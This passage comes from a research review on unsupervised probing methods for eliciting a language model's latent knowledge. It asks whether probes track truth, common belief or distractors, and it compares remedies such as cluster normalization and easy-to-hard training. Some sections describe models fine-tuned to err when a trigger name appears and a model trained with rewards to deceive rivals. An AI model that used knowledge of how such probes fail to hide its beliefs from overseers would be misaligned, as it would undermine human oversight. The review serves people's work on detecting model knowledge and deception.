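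The researchers argue that a method that detected knowledge would not depend on such details. They also see no principled way to choose among prompts, since picking the most accurate one requires knowing the correct answers. Training on several prompt templates at once, as Burns and colleagues had done, did not change accuracy much on the other datasets.

It's debatable whether this detail is irrelevant, though, because the instruction warns against common myths and the benchmark's questions are about such myths. A model that has read both the myth and the correction should find the correction more likely after such a warning. The wording might therefore have made truth more prominent relative to common belief, which would make this experiment the most relevant one to popular misconceptions.

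The scores cannot confirm this, because the researchers chose the direction of each probe by its accuracy. A probe that followed the myths would have scored as well as one that followed the truth. The poor results with the default prompt therefore suggest that the probes followed neither truth nor the myths consistently. The better results with the other prompts could come from following either, although truth is the more natural explanation given the instruction.

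### Distractors in mathematics problems

In 2026, Canavan and colleagues extended these tests to more methods and a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. They tested CCS and PCA probes, several ways of prompting the model, combinations of many probes, and an easy-to-hard probe trained on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger. The model saw two solutions to a GSM8K problem, one correct and one incorrect, and had to judge whether the first was more correct than the second.

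In one test, the researchers added a sentence in which the user is unsure but reports that a professor gave a particular answer, taken from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. In the others, they changed the punctuation or tense of a randomly chosen solution.

The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods far more than the changes in punctuation or tense did. The easy-to-hard methods also lost accuracy, even though they had correct answers to some easy questions.

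Salience could plausibly explain the difference, but the professor's opinion is also the only one of the three features that looks like evidence. Professors are usually right about school mathematics, and the prompt doesn't reveal that this one is right only half the time. All the methods also required the model to judge the solutions without writing out its working, so it was probably unsure about many of them. A person in that position would reasonably give some weight to a professor's answer.

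A method that accurately reported the model's best estimate could therefore have lost accuracy too. In Friedl and colleagues' terms, its answers would have been honest but not truthful. Researchers could test this by replacing the professor with someone whose opinion is worthless, such as a person who is guessing. If the methods followed the guess as closely as the professor's answer, salience would be the better explanation.

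### Competing features that are already in the data

Planted features are artificial, so Canavan and colleagues also used two datasets in which every text already has more than one label. One was LIAR, the collection of PolitiFact statements. Every method followed political stance when the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, as it should. When the prompt asked about factual correctness, every method except combinations of many PCA probes still followed political stance.

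Asking a clear question was therefore not enough to make most of the methods follow the feature it asked about. However, PolitiFact statements often concern details of budgets or voting records that a model with 8 billion parameters might not know. If the model could not tell which statements were correct, political stance may have been the only one of the two features that the methods could detect. But the combined PCA probes succeeded, which suggests that the activations did contain some information about correctness.

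Civil Comments contains comments from news websites, with labels for features such as toxicity and sexual explicitness. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the results of every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the correct labels, or better. Lack of knowledge is a less convincing explanation here, because even a fairly small model should recognize sexual language. A different method was the exception on the other dataset, so no method avoided the competing feature on both.

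A distractor can also go unnoticed. In a third dataset, the task was to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. The unsupervised methods did badly even when the training data contained equal numbers of each. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to salient features such as length. The safe and malicious sequences were similar in length, so sorting them by length would have revealed almost nothing about which were malicious.

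The results often got worse when nearly all the training sequences were safe, as they would be in practice. With 99% or 100% safe examples, no method that learned from this data had an AUROC above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which wasn't trained on it, reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B model.

### Questions with no correct answer

Canavan and colleagues studied what happens when some questions have no correct answer. They mixed solutions to GSM8K problems with political value claims, such as the claim that the law should treat the right to bear arms as part of personal liberty. They used GPT-4o mini to turn each claim into an answer to a question and to make sure that it could not be objectively right or wrong. They tested Llama 3.1 70B.

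A good method would give very high scores to correct solutions, very low scores to incorrect ones, and scores in the middle to political claims. The researchers measured this with what they call relative confidence. If G stands for the scores on mathematics and P for the scores on politics, it is

½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²],

where Var is the variance, a measure of how spread out the scores are, and μ is the average. The following invented cases show how it behaves:

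| Scores on political claims | Var(G) | Var(P) | Difference in averages | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the middle | 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 94% |
| As spread out as the mathematics scores | 4 | 4 | 0 | 50% |
| In a different range altogether | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10% |

Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics problems, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached a relative confidence of 60%. Even at 60%, if the two averages were equal, the political scores would have two-thirds the variance of the mathematics scores. A probe trained with correct labels for the mathematics problems and a target of 0.5 for the political claims did well, so the activations contained the information needed to treat the two differently.

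The methods failed in different ways. According to Canavan and colleagues, some of the unsupervised methods had only learned to distinguish mathematics from politics. This produces a very low relative confidence, but that number is a poor measure of how much confidence a method assigned to any political claim. Bootstrapped prompting classified all the politically liberal answers as correct.

The bootstrapping result is worrying because the labels were confident and followed a consistent pattern, just as they would if the method had found the truth. The researchers did not measure how common these views were among the public or in the training text, so the result doesn't show that the method settled on common opinion. The difference between liberal and conservative claims may just have been the easiest pattern to continue. The researchers also acknowledge that mixing school mathematics with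 political values is unrealistic, and that the contrast made it easier for some methods to sort the examples by source.

### Testing for widely held false beliefs

The competing features in these experiments are words, opinions, punctuation, tenses, topics or attitudes, never a false claim that most people believe. Alice's opinion appears once, in the prompt, but a popular misconception may have appeared thousands of times in the model's training data, along with reasons for believing it. The experiments show that unsupervised methods can follow a feature other than truth if it is prominent enough, but they don't show whether common belief is that prominent.

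Farquhar and colleagues expect that better methods would avoid distractors like "Banana" and "Shed" but still fail to distinguish a model's knowledge from beliefs it attributes to others. So far there is little direct evidence for this prediction. They tried to show CCS following the mistaken beliefs that go with a political stance, but their probes were inconsistent and inaccurate.

Common belief is difficult to plant as a feature because researchers cannot randomly assign what the public believes. They can instead use claims on which truth and common belief are uncorrelated, treat common belief as the feature, and calculate T and F as before. The test would be worth repeating with common belief wrong on 5%, 25% and 50% of the claims, because a probe could learn a different mixture of truth and common belief in each case.

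*TruthEval* (2024) already provides some of the material for this test. It contains 885 statements in six categories, including facts, misconceptions, conspiracies and stereotypes, and describes misconceptions as claims that science has refuted but most people believe. Its facts, however, are meant to be statements that everyone believes, so researchers would need to add surprising truths. They would also need to add survey figures for every claim.

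Some of the false answers should contain a negation, so that a method can't succeed by preferring sceptical answers. These need careful writing, because denying a myth usually produces a true statement, such as "No, the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon." Namjoo and colleagues gave this example to the language model that helped them write questions, and instructed it to negate something other than the misconception itself.

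A more controlled test would create the common beliefs. Slocum and colleagues implanted false claims by training models on synthetic documents, and researchers could adapt this to separate how often a claim appears from how many people believe it. They would invent a few hundred claims and assign each one at random to a group:

| What the documents contain | What the model should learn |
|---|---|
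| Many texts assert a false answer and a few reliable ones correct it | The false answer is popular |
| Many texts report that most people believe a false answer, and explain why it is wrong | The false answer is commonly believed, but few texts assert it |
| All the texts give the correct answer | Nothing competes with the truth |

They would then run CCS, ICM and other methods on all the claims without labels. A method that accepted the false answers only in the first group would be following how often a claim is repeated. A method that also accepted them in the second group would be following common belief even where almost every text rejects it.

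The problem with the first group is that enough repetition could change what the model itself believes. Researchers would have to check for this separately, for example by giving the model practical tasks that depend on the claim. They would also need to run the methods before implanting the claim, as a baseline. When Slocum and colleagues applied their truth probes to conversations, the probes often favoured the false version even in a model that had never read the synthetic documents, probably because they worked less well on conversations.

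As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published either test for an unsupervised method. Wen, Wu and colleagues came close with their test of surprising truths and common misconceptions during pretraining, but they gave the model labelled examples.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports the closest test that examines a model's internals, using models including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B. The researchers trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements and applied it to falsehoods that people believed in a past era. They trained a second probe to separate claims that people of the era believed from claims that were false for that era. The two probes' directions were nearly at right angles, so they picked up largely different information.

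This suggests that truth and a group's beliefs do not have to be entangled in a model's activations, which is good news. But it also means that there is a direction for the group's beliefs that an unsupervised method could find. Both probes learned from labels, so the experiment does not show which direction a method would find without them. The paper also cautions that its truth probes might track how coherent or likely a statement is, and the beliefs of a past era may be easier to tell apart from truth than common beliefs today.

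## Ways to reduce the confound and how well they work

If truth and common belief lie along different directions in a model's activations, researchers could try to steer an unsupervised method away from common belief. They have tried removing the competing feature before training, adding some correct labels, and combining many probes. Most of these tests used planted distractors, so there is little evidence about how well the methods work on popular misconceptions.

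### Normalizing within groups of similar questions

Ordinary normalization subtracts one average from all the "Yes" texts and another from all the "No" texts. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* proposes doing this separately for each group of similar questions:

1. Average the activations of the two texts in each contrast pair.
2. Use a clustering algorithm to group the pairs whose averages are similar.
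3. Within each cluster, subtract the average of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text and divide by their standard deviation. Do the same for the "No" texts.
4. Train a CCS or PCA probe on the result.

The algorithm finds the clusters by itself, so researchers do not have to know what the distracting feature is.

The film reviews followed by "Banana" or "Shed" show why this can help. Suppose that one direction in the activations combines the added word with the answer:

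| End of the text | Original value | After ordinary normalization | After cluster normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| "positive. Shed" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "negative. Shed" | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| "positive. Banana" | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| "negative. Banana" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The feature averages 0 across all the "positive" texts in the dataset, so ordinary normalization leaves it unchanged. Within the "Shed" cluster, it has a value of 1 for every "positive" text, so subtracting the cluster's average removes it. Information about the correct answer survives because each cluster contains both good reviews, for which "positive" is right, and bad reviews, for which it is wrong.

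This only works if the clusters do not correspond to the correct answers. If one cluster contained only good reviews, every "positive" text in it would be right, and subtracting the average would remove the truth as well. That could happen if the model represents the quality of the review in the same way in both halves of a pair. The researchers assume that the averages contain no such information, which they say seems to hold in practice but may need further investigation.

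They tested the method in 2024, mainly on Mistral-7B. These are average accuracies, with a probe trained on correct labels for comparison:

| Test | PCA, ordinary | PCA, clusters | CCS, ordinary | CCS, clusters | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with random words | 51% | 81% | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Reviews with Alice's opinion | 68% | 69% | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| CommonClaim, default prompt | 66% | 66% | 66% | 65% | 81% |
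| CommonClaim, literal prompt | 79% | 79% | 73% | 74% | 81% |
| CommonClaim, professor prompt | 79% | 79% | 76% | 76% | 81% |

Cluster normalization helped a lot with random words, and it also helped on five other models. With Alice's opinion, it helped CCS but barely changed PCA. Only a few of the CCS probes on Mistral-7B had tracked Alice's opinion before normalization, so the gain for CCS does not come only from probes that stopped tracking it.

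CommonClaim is the most relevant of these datasets because many of its claims are common misconceptions, and cluster normalization made no real difference on it. The researchers say this is because there was no distracting feature to remove. Common belief could have been one, but cluster normalization would not have removed it. In the pair about shaving, the popular answer might have a value of 1 along a common-belief direction and the unpopular answer −1. Their average is 0, as it is for every other pair, so the clusters cannot reflect common belief.

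Putting all the misconceptions in their own cluster would not help either. If "Yes" were the popular answer to half of them, common belief would average 0 within the cluster, so subtracting the averages would not remove it. If "Yes" were the popular answer to all of them, subtracting the averages would remove both common belief and truth.

The method also did worse on a newer test, in which Canavan and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 8B with the mathematics problems where a professor endorses one of two solutions. It did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA. This is a single negative result, since they did not run the method on their other datasets. One possible reason is that the professor gives a different number in each problem, so the problems in which the professor backs the first solution may have too little in common to form a cluster, whereas every "Shed" review ends in the same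 word.

### Removing a feature that researchers can label

When researchers know what the distracting feature is, they can remove it directly. Ordinary normalization already does this for the final "Yes" or "No". For another feature, researchers could label each text as having it or not, and find the direction u, of length 1, that runs between the average activations of the two groups. They would then replace each activation φ with

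φ − (u · φ)u,

which has no component along u. This requires labels for the feature but none for the truth.

It might work for punctuation or a professor's opinion. Common belief is more difficult because it nearly always agrees with truth. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a PCA probe, that the two halves of each pair differ by 2 units along the truth direction and 3 units along the common-belief direction, and that 5 of 1,000 questions involve misconceptions. Survey data tells the researchers which half of each pair most people believe. On average, the popular half differs from the other by 3 units along the common-belief direction and by

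0.995 × 2 − 0.005 × 2 = 1.98

units along the truth direction. The direction they remove is therefore a mixture of both. The two halves of an ordinary pair were about 3.6 units apart before the removal, and only about 0.02 units apart afterwards. Truth has almost disappeared from 995 of the questions.

If common belief is instead wrong on half of the questions, the popular member of a pair is true as often as it is false, so the average difference along the truth direction is 0. Removing the feature then takes away only common belief and leaves the 2 units of truth on every question. Balancing the questions without removing the feature would not be enough, because a PCA probe would pick up common belief, which varies more than truth.

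However, to build a set like this, researchers must know which popular answers are wrong. They would then have correct labels for misconception questions, which they could use to train or choose a probe.

### Training on easy questions with known answers

Easy-to-hard training gives up the goal of using no labels at all, because it relies on easy questions with known answers.

There is some evidence that such probes can recover correct answers even when a model's output is wrong. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, fine-tuned models to make systematic mistakes in mathematics whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes could still recover the correct answers, even on problems harder than those used to train the probes. But this may be harder for a popular misconception, which a model learns in pretraining rather than from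 a small amount of fine-tuning, and which has no trigger like Bob's name.

In the 2026 tests, easy-to-hard probes trained on simple number comparisons did not avoid the competing features. Canavan and colleagues added other easy datasets, but preliminary results on the mathematics problems were similar.

Labels on easy questions cannot distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for common belief if the common answer to every question is correct. Both probes would get a perfect score, however many such questions were added.

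More recently, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrated this kind of ambiguity in a simple game. The prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should report the true value to an ally and the opposite value to a rival. In conversations with allies, "the true value" and "the answer the model should give" are always the same, so training a probe on either label is exactly the same calculation. In conversations with rivals, the two labels are always opposite.

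Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it gave every rival in the test a false answer. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, meaning it almost always scored true values below false ones. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000.

The first probe's failure was not inevitable. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret value was, probes trained only on allies reached 0.815 and 0.969. In another experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B, two probes were 100% accurate on new conversations with allies but had AUROCs of 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. Perfect accuracy on conversations with allies therefore did not show which label a probe would predict when the labels differed.

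The probe trained on both kinds of conversation had about twice as many examples, so the change in the labels may not explain all of the improvement. The prompt also stated the secret value, and the probe may have read a copy of it from the activations. A model's information about hair growth is probably harder to find. The game also tested truth against a prescribed answer rather than common belief, although the labels are ambiguous in the same way.

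### What ten labelled misconceptions can do

Jayabahu's remedy was to add labelled cases in which the two explanations disagree. For common belief, these are misconception questions. Suppose that researchers have 1,000 easy questions on which the common answer is right, and two probes that each make random errors 10% of the time. They then find the correct answers to ten misconception questions:

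| Probe | Correct on 1,000 easy questions | Correct on 10 misconception questions |
|---|---|---|
| Follows truth | about 900 | about 9 |
| Follows common belief | about 900 | about 1 |

The probe that follows truth will get at least six of the ten right 99.8% of the time, so ten questions are enough to distinguish it from a probe that follows common belief, which the first 1,000 could not do. They are less useful for judging a probe that uses both features. If it followed common belief on 40% of questions, it would get about six of the ten right, with a margin of error of about 30 percentage points.

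It also matters how researchers use the ten labels. Choosing between two finished probes is easy, but adding the ten questions to the training data may have little effect. Suppose that the loss is the same negative logarithm as in pretraining, and that common belief is more salient, so its probe gives the common answer a probability of 0.95 on every question, while the truth probe gives the true answer only 0.85. The total losses are:

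| Probe | 1,000 easy questions | 10 misconception questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows truth | 162.5 | 1.6 | 164.1 |
| Follows common belief | 51.3 | 30.0 | 81.3 |

The probe that gets all ten misconceptions wrong still has the lower loss. For the truth probe's loss to be lower, each misconception question would have to count about four times as much as an easy one. Longer training could also help, because the truth probe could become more confident without making mistakes.

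Even a probe that gets all ten right might be following what well-informed people say, because people can label a misconception only after someone has corrected it:

| Probe follows | Easy questions | Misconceptions that experts have corrected | Errors that nobody has corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Right | Right | Right |
| What most people say | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| What well-informed people say | Right | Right | Wrong |

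Using labelled misconceptions assumes that the errors people have corrected resemble those they have not. That may be reasonable if the model represents both kinds of error in the same way. But many texts explain why famous myths are false, and no such texts exist for undiscovered errors. No set of labelled questions can test a method on undiscovered errors, since nobody knows the answers.

### Adding easy labels to the CCS loss

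Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues hoped that easy labels and unsupervised training would make up for each other's weaknesses. Unsupervised training finds distinctions that are prominent in the hard questions, and the easy labels could then rule out those that have nothing to do with truth. One way to do this is to train a single probe on both at once:

total loss = CCS loss on the hard questions + λ × labelled loss on the easy questions,

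where λ sets how much the easy labels count.

This did not fix the problem on LIAR, where the combined probe still matched political stance better than correctness. A linear probe can follow political stance and still do well on statements about numbers because it can add two directions together. One identifies true statements about numbers, and the other separates left-wing from right-wing statements. Number statements have no political stance, so they vary little along the second direction, and the probe can give that direction a large weight without increasing its loss on the easy questions. The experiment did not test this explanation, but it suggests that easy questions need to contain the distracting feature for their labels to rule it out.

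With common belief, the easy questions do contain the feature, but it agrees with the labels. In the earlier CCS example, the common-belief probe had a loss of 0.0025 and the truth probe had a loss of 0.0225. If the common-belief probe is also more confident on the easy questions, its loss is lower there too. Both terms are then lower for the common-belief probe, so its total loss is lower whatever the value of λ.

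### Combining many probes

Even if the most prominent direction isn't truth, truth could be among the next hundred, so Canavan and colleagues combined the scores of 128 or 256 probes and tried two ways of weighting them. The probes either had random weights or were the directions found by principal component analysis, starting with the one along which the pairs differ most.

*Consensus weighting* uses no labels. The researchers add the probes one at a time and compare each new probe's answers with those of the current combination. If they agree on more than half of the examples, the new probe gets a weight of 1. Otherwise it gets −1, which reverses its answers. Without this step the probes might cancel one another out, because which end of each probe means "true" is arbitrary.

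*Easy-to-hard weighting* gives more weight to probes that do well on easy labelled questions. The weight of a probe is proportional to

e^((AUROC − 0.5) / 0.1).

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy questions therefore gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6, and about 55 times the weight of one at chance. But a single probe with 0.9 among 127 at chance would have only 30% of the total weight.

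On LIAR, combinations of PCA probes followed correctness more than political stance, but combinations of random probes did not. A random direction picks up many features, especially those that vary most, so adding up many random probes may mainly strengthen the most prominent feature. PCA directions are at right angles to one another, so political stance might dominate only one or two of them, and the others could add information about correctness.

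It is less clear why consensus weighting should have helped the PCA probes. By construction, the scores of different PCA directions are uncorrelated on the training data, so each new direction will tend to agree with the combination on about half of the examples. This leaves little reason to choose one sign for the direction over the other.

The success on LIAR did not carry over to Civil Comments. On the mixture of mathematics and politics, the PCA combination with easy-to-hard weighting was worse than the best methods at recognizing correct mathematical solutions. Canavan and colleagues also tried rescaling the probes so that those with widely spread scores would not dominate the total. This made performance worse in a test on the problems that included a professor's opinion.

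A combination of probes counts as a success if it matches correctness better than stance, even if it isn't very accurate. For example, 60% agreement with correctness and 55% with stance would be enough. Canavan and colleagues conclude that combining probes helps occasionally but not reliably.

Both kinds of weighting are predictably weak on popular misconceptions. Consensus weighting, like a majority vote, favours whatever the probes have in common, which may be common belief. Easy-to-hard weighting gives high weights to all probes that do well on the easy questions. A probe that tracks common belief will also do well on them unless they include some misconceptions.

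### Whether researchers could list the candidates

Burns proposes listing every feature that behaves like truth and then choosing among them. He expects a model to represent whether a claim is true and whether people would accept it, because both are often useful for predicting text. Representing what one particular celebrity would think of every claim would be useful less often. If there are only eight candidates, three well-chosen yes-or-no facts are enough to identify one of them.

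To find the candidates, researchers could train one probe, then look for another that also has a low loss but whose answers are uncorrelated with those of the first. It would be hard to separate truth from popular misconceptions this way. If truth and common belief agree on 995 of 1,000 balanced questions, their correlation is 0.99, so a search that had already found common belief would rule out truth. The search would have to use questions on which the two often disagree.

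Burns has also suggested a test that could identify which candidate feature tracks common belief, without using known answers or misconception questions. On questions that are too hard for people but not for the model, a feature for what people would say should give uncertain scores, while a feature for the model's own belief should give confident ones. But people often have confident opinions about questions they cannot answer, and the CCS loss rewards confident scores whether or not they are justified. The test also works only if the model knows things that people don't and researchers can find questions about them.

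Farquhar and colleagues expect a long list of candidates, because it is useful for a model to represent the beliefs of many groups and people. In a post about the same research, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues add that some features may appear only in response to a particular prompt, so a search with one prompt could miss the model's own knowledge. They also doubt that researchers could easily pick the right candidate even from a short list. A very capable model could simulate characters that aren't human, so a feature that gives confident answers to questions too hard for humans might still belong to a simulated character. Such characters might agree on every question with a known answer but disagree about important predictions.

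How well ten labelled misconceptions can identify truth depends on the number of candidates. A candidate unrelated to the answers has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. Luck is not a serious problem with five candidates, but with 10,000, about ten would pass by chance, and researchers would need more labels. Using 20 labels would reduce the expected number of lucky candidates to about 0.01. Extra labels would not remove a candidate such as expert opinion, which passes because it is right about every misconception that people have corrected.

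Neither side has much direct evidence. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge having no solid empirical evidence against a short list. They think their test on mistaken political beliefs may have failed because the model was too weak or their code had a bug. Most of them still gave their hypothesis about a 90–95% chance of being right, and one gave it 75%.

They list some results that would change their minds, such as showing that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from the knowledge of characters it simulates, or finding an objective way to tell whether the features a method finds include the model's own knowledge. The finding that the directions for truth and for the beliefs of a past era are nearly perpendicular is a small step towards the first, but neither direction necessarily represents what the model itself believes.

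### Stronger consistency conditions

CCS checks only that a statement and its opposite get opposite scores, and common belief passes this check. Other conditions might be harder to satisfy. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, added one to a probing method called VINC-S, which trains a probe to give similar scores to different wordings of the same claim. This should help exclude features that depend on wording, such as whether a sentence contains a negation. It does little against common belief, since people who think shaving makes hair thicker would probably also agree that shaved hair grows back coarser.

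A better hope is to check claims against other claims. Consider these statements:

- A: Shaving leaves the root of the hair unchanged.
- B: Only the root determines how thick the hair grows.
- C: Shaving does not make hair grow back thicker.

If A and B are both true, C must be true. The laws of probability therefore require that

Pr(C) ≥ Pr(A) + Pr(B) − 1.

Suppose most people accept A and B but reject C. A common-belief probe might score A and B at 0.95 and C at 0.05, although the rule requires C to score at least 0.90. A truth probe that scored all three at 0.85 would easily satisfy the rule. The rule can therefore expose an isolated myth that contradicts other things people believe.

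The effect on training might still be small. If the penalty is the square of the shortfall, the myth's penalty is 0.85² ≈ 0.72. Five such myths among 1,000 questions add about 0.0036 to the average loss. This raises the common-belief probe's loss from 0.0025 to 0.0061, still well below the truth probe's 0.0225. Researchers could give the rule more weight or concentrate on claims they suspect are myths. They would also have to write down the links between claims, and people may have no opinion on a statement as technical as B.

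Common belief is also more consistent in one form than in another. Suppose that three equally large groups of people hold the following views about two unrelated claims, X and Y:

| | X | Y | Both X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Group 2 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Group 3 | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Majority | Accept | Accept | Reject |

Suppose a third of people accept both X and Y, a third accept only X, and a third accept only Y. Each person is consistent, but the majority accepts X and accepts Y while rejecting X and Y together. A probe that gave the majority answer to each question would therefore fail a check that the three answers are consistent. A probe that gave the share of people who accept each claim would pass, because its scores of ⅔, ⅔ and ⅓ satisfy the laws of probability. An average of consistent sets of beliefs always satisfies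 those laws. Stricter consistency rules could therefore catch a probe for majority answers and still miss one for the share of believers, except where individual people contradict themselves.

Consistency is even less useful against a whole false worldview. Suppose the names France and Japan were swapped in every true statement about the two countries, along with the names of their cities, rivers and rulers. The resulting account would be false, but it would keep every logical relation between the statements, so no rule of logic could distinguish it from the true one. The altered Wikipedia paragraphs posed much the same problem for Krestnikov's models.

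Real worldviews are less tidy, but their believers can often explain away objections. Someone who thinks star signs shape personality can also believe that scientists test astrology the wrong way. Shrivastava and colleagues' warning about consistent and salient false beliefs applies to such cases. Farquhar and colleagues expect that a model's representation of another agent's beliefs would also satisfy new consistency conditions.

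Canavan and colleagues tested no consistency conditions beyond those in CCS and bootstrapping, so their 2026 results do not settle how much stricter conditions would help. Stricter conditions seem most promising for isolated myths on subjects where the model has learned many related facts.

### What each remedy needs and what can still go wrong

| Remedy | Information it needs | Remaining failure |
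|---|---|---|
| Normalizing within clusters | Unlabelled questions only | Leaves common belief in place, because it reverses with the answer just as truth does |
| Removing a known feature | A label for the feature on every text | Removes truth as well if the two nearly always agree |
| Training on easy questions | Correct answers to easy questions | Cannot separate truth from common belief if they agree on all the easy questions |
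| Adding labelled misconceptions | Correct answers to some misconception questions | May follow expert opinion, including errors that nobody has corrected |
| Adding easy labels to the CCS loss | Correct answers to easy questions, plus unlabelled hard ones | May follow a feature that the easy questions lack, or one that agrees with their labels |
| Combining probes by consensus | Unlabelled hard questions | Strengthens whatever feature the probes share |
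| Combining probes by easy labels | Correct answers to easy questions | Gives a high weight to common-belief probes |
| Listing the candidates | A way to find every candidate and some means of choosing | The list may be long, or several candidates may fit all the known answers |
| Stronger consistency conditions | Rules that connect different claims | Accepts a false worldview that is coherent |
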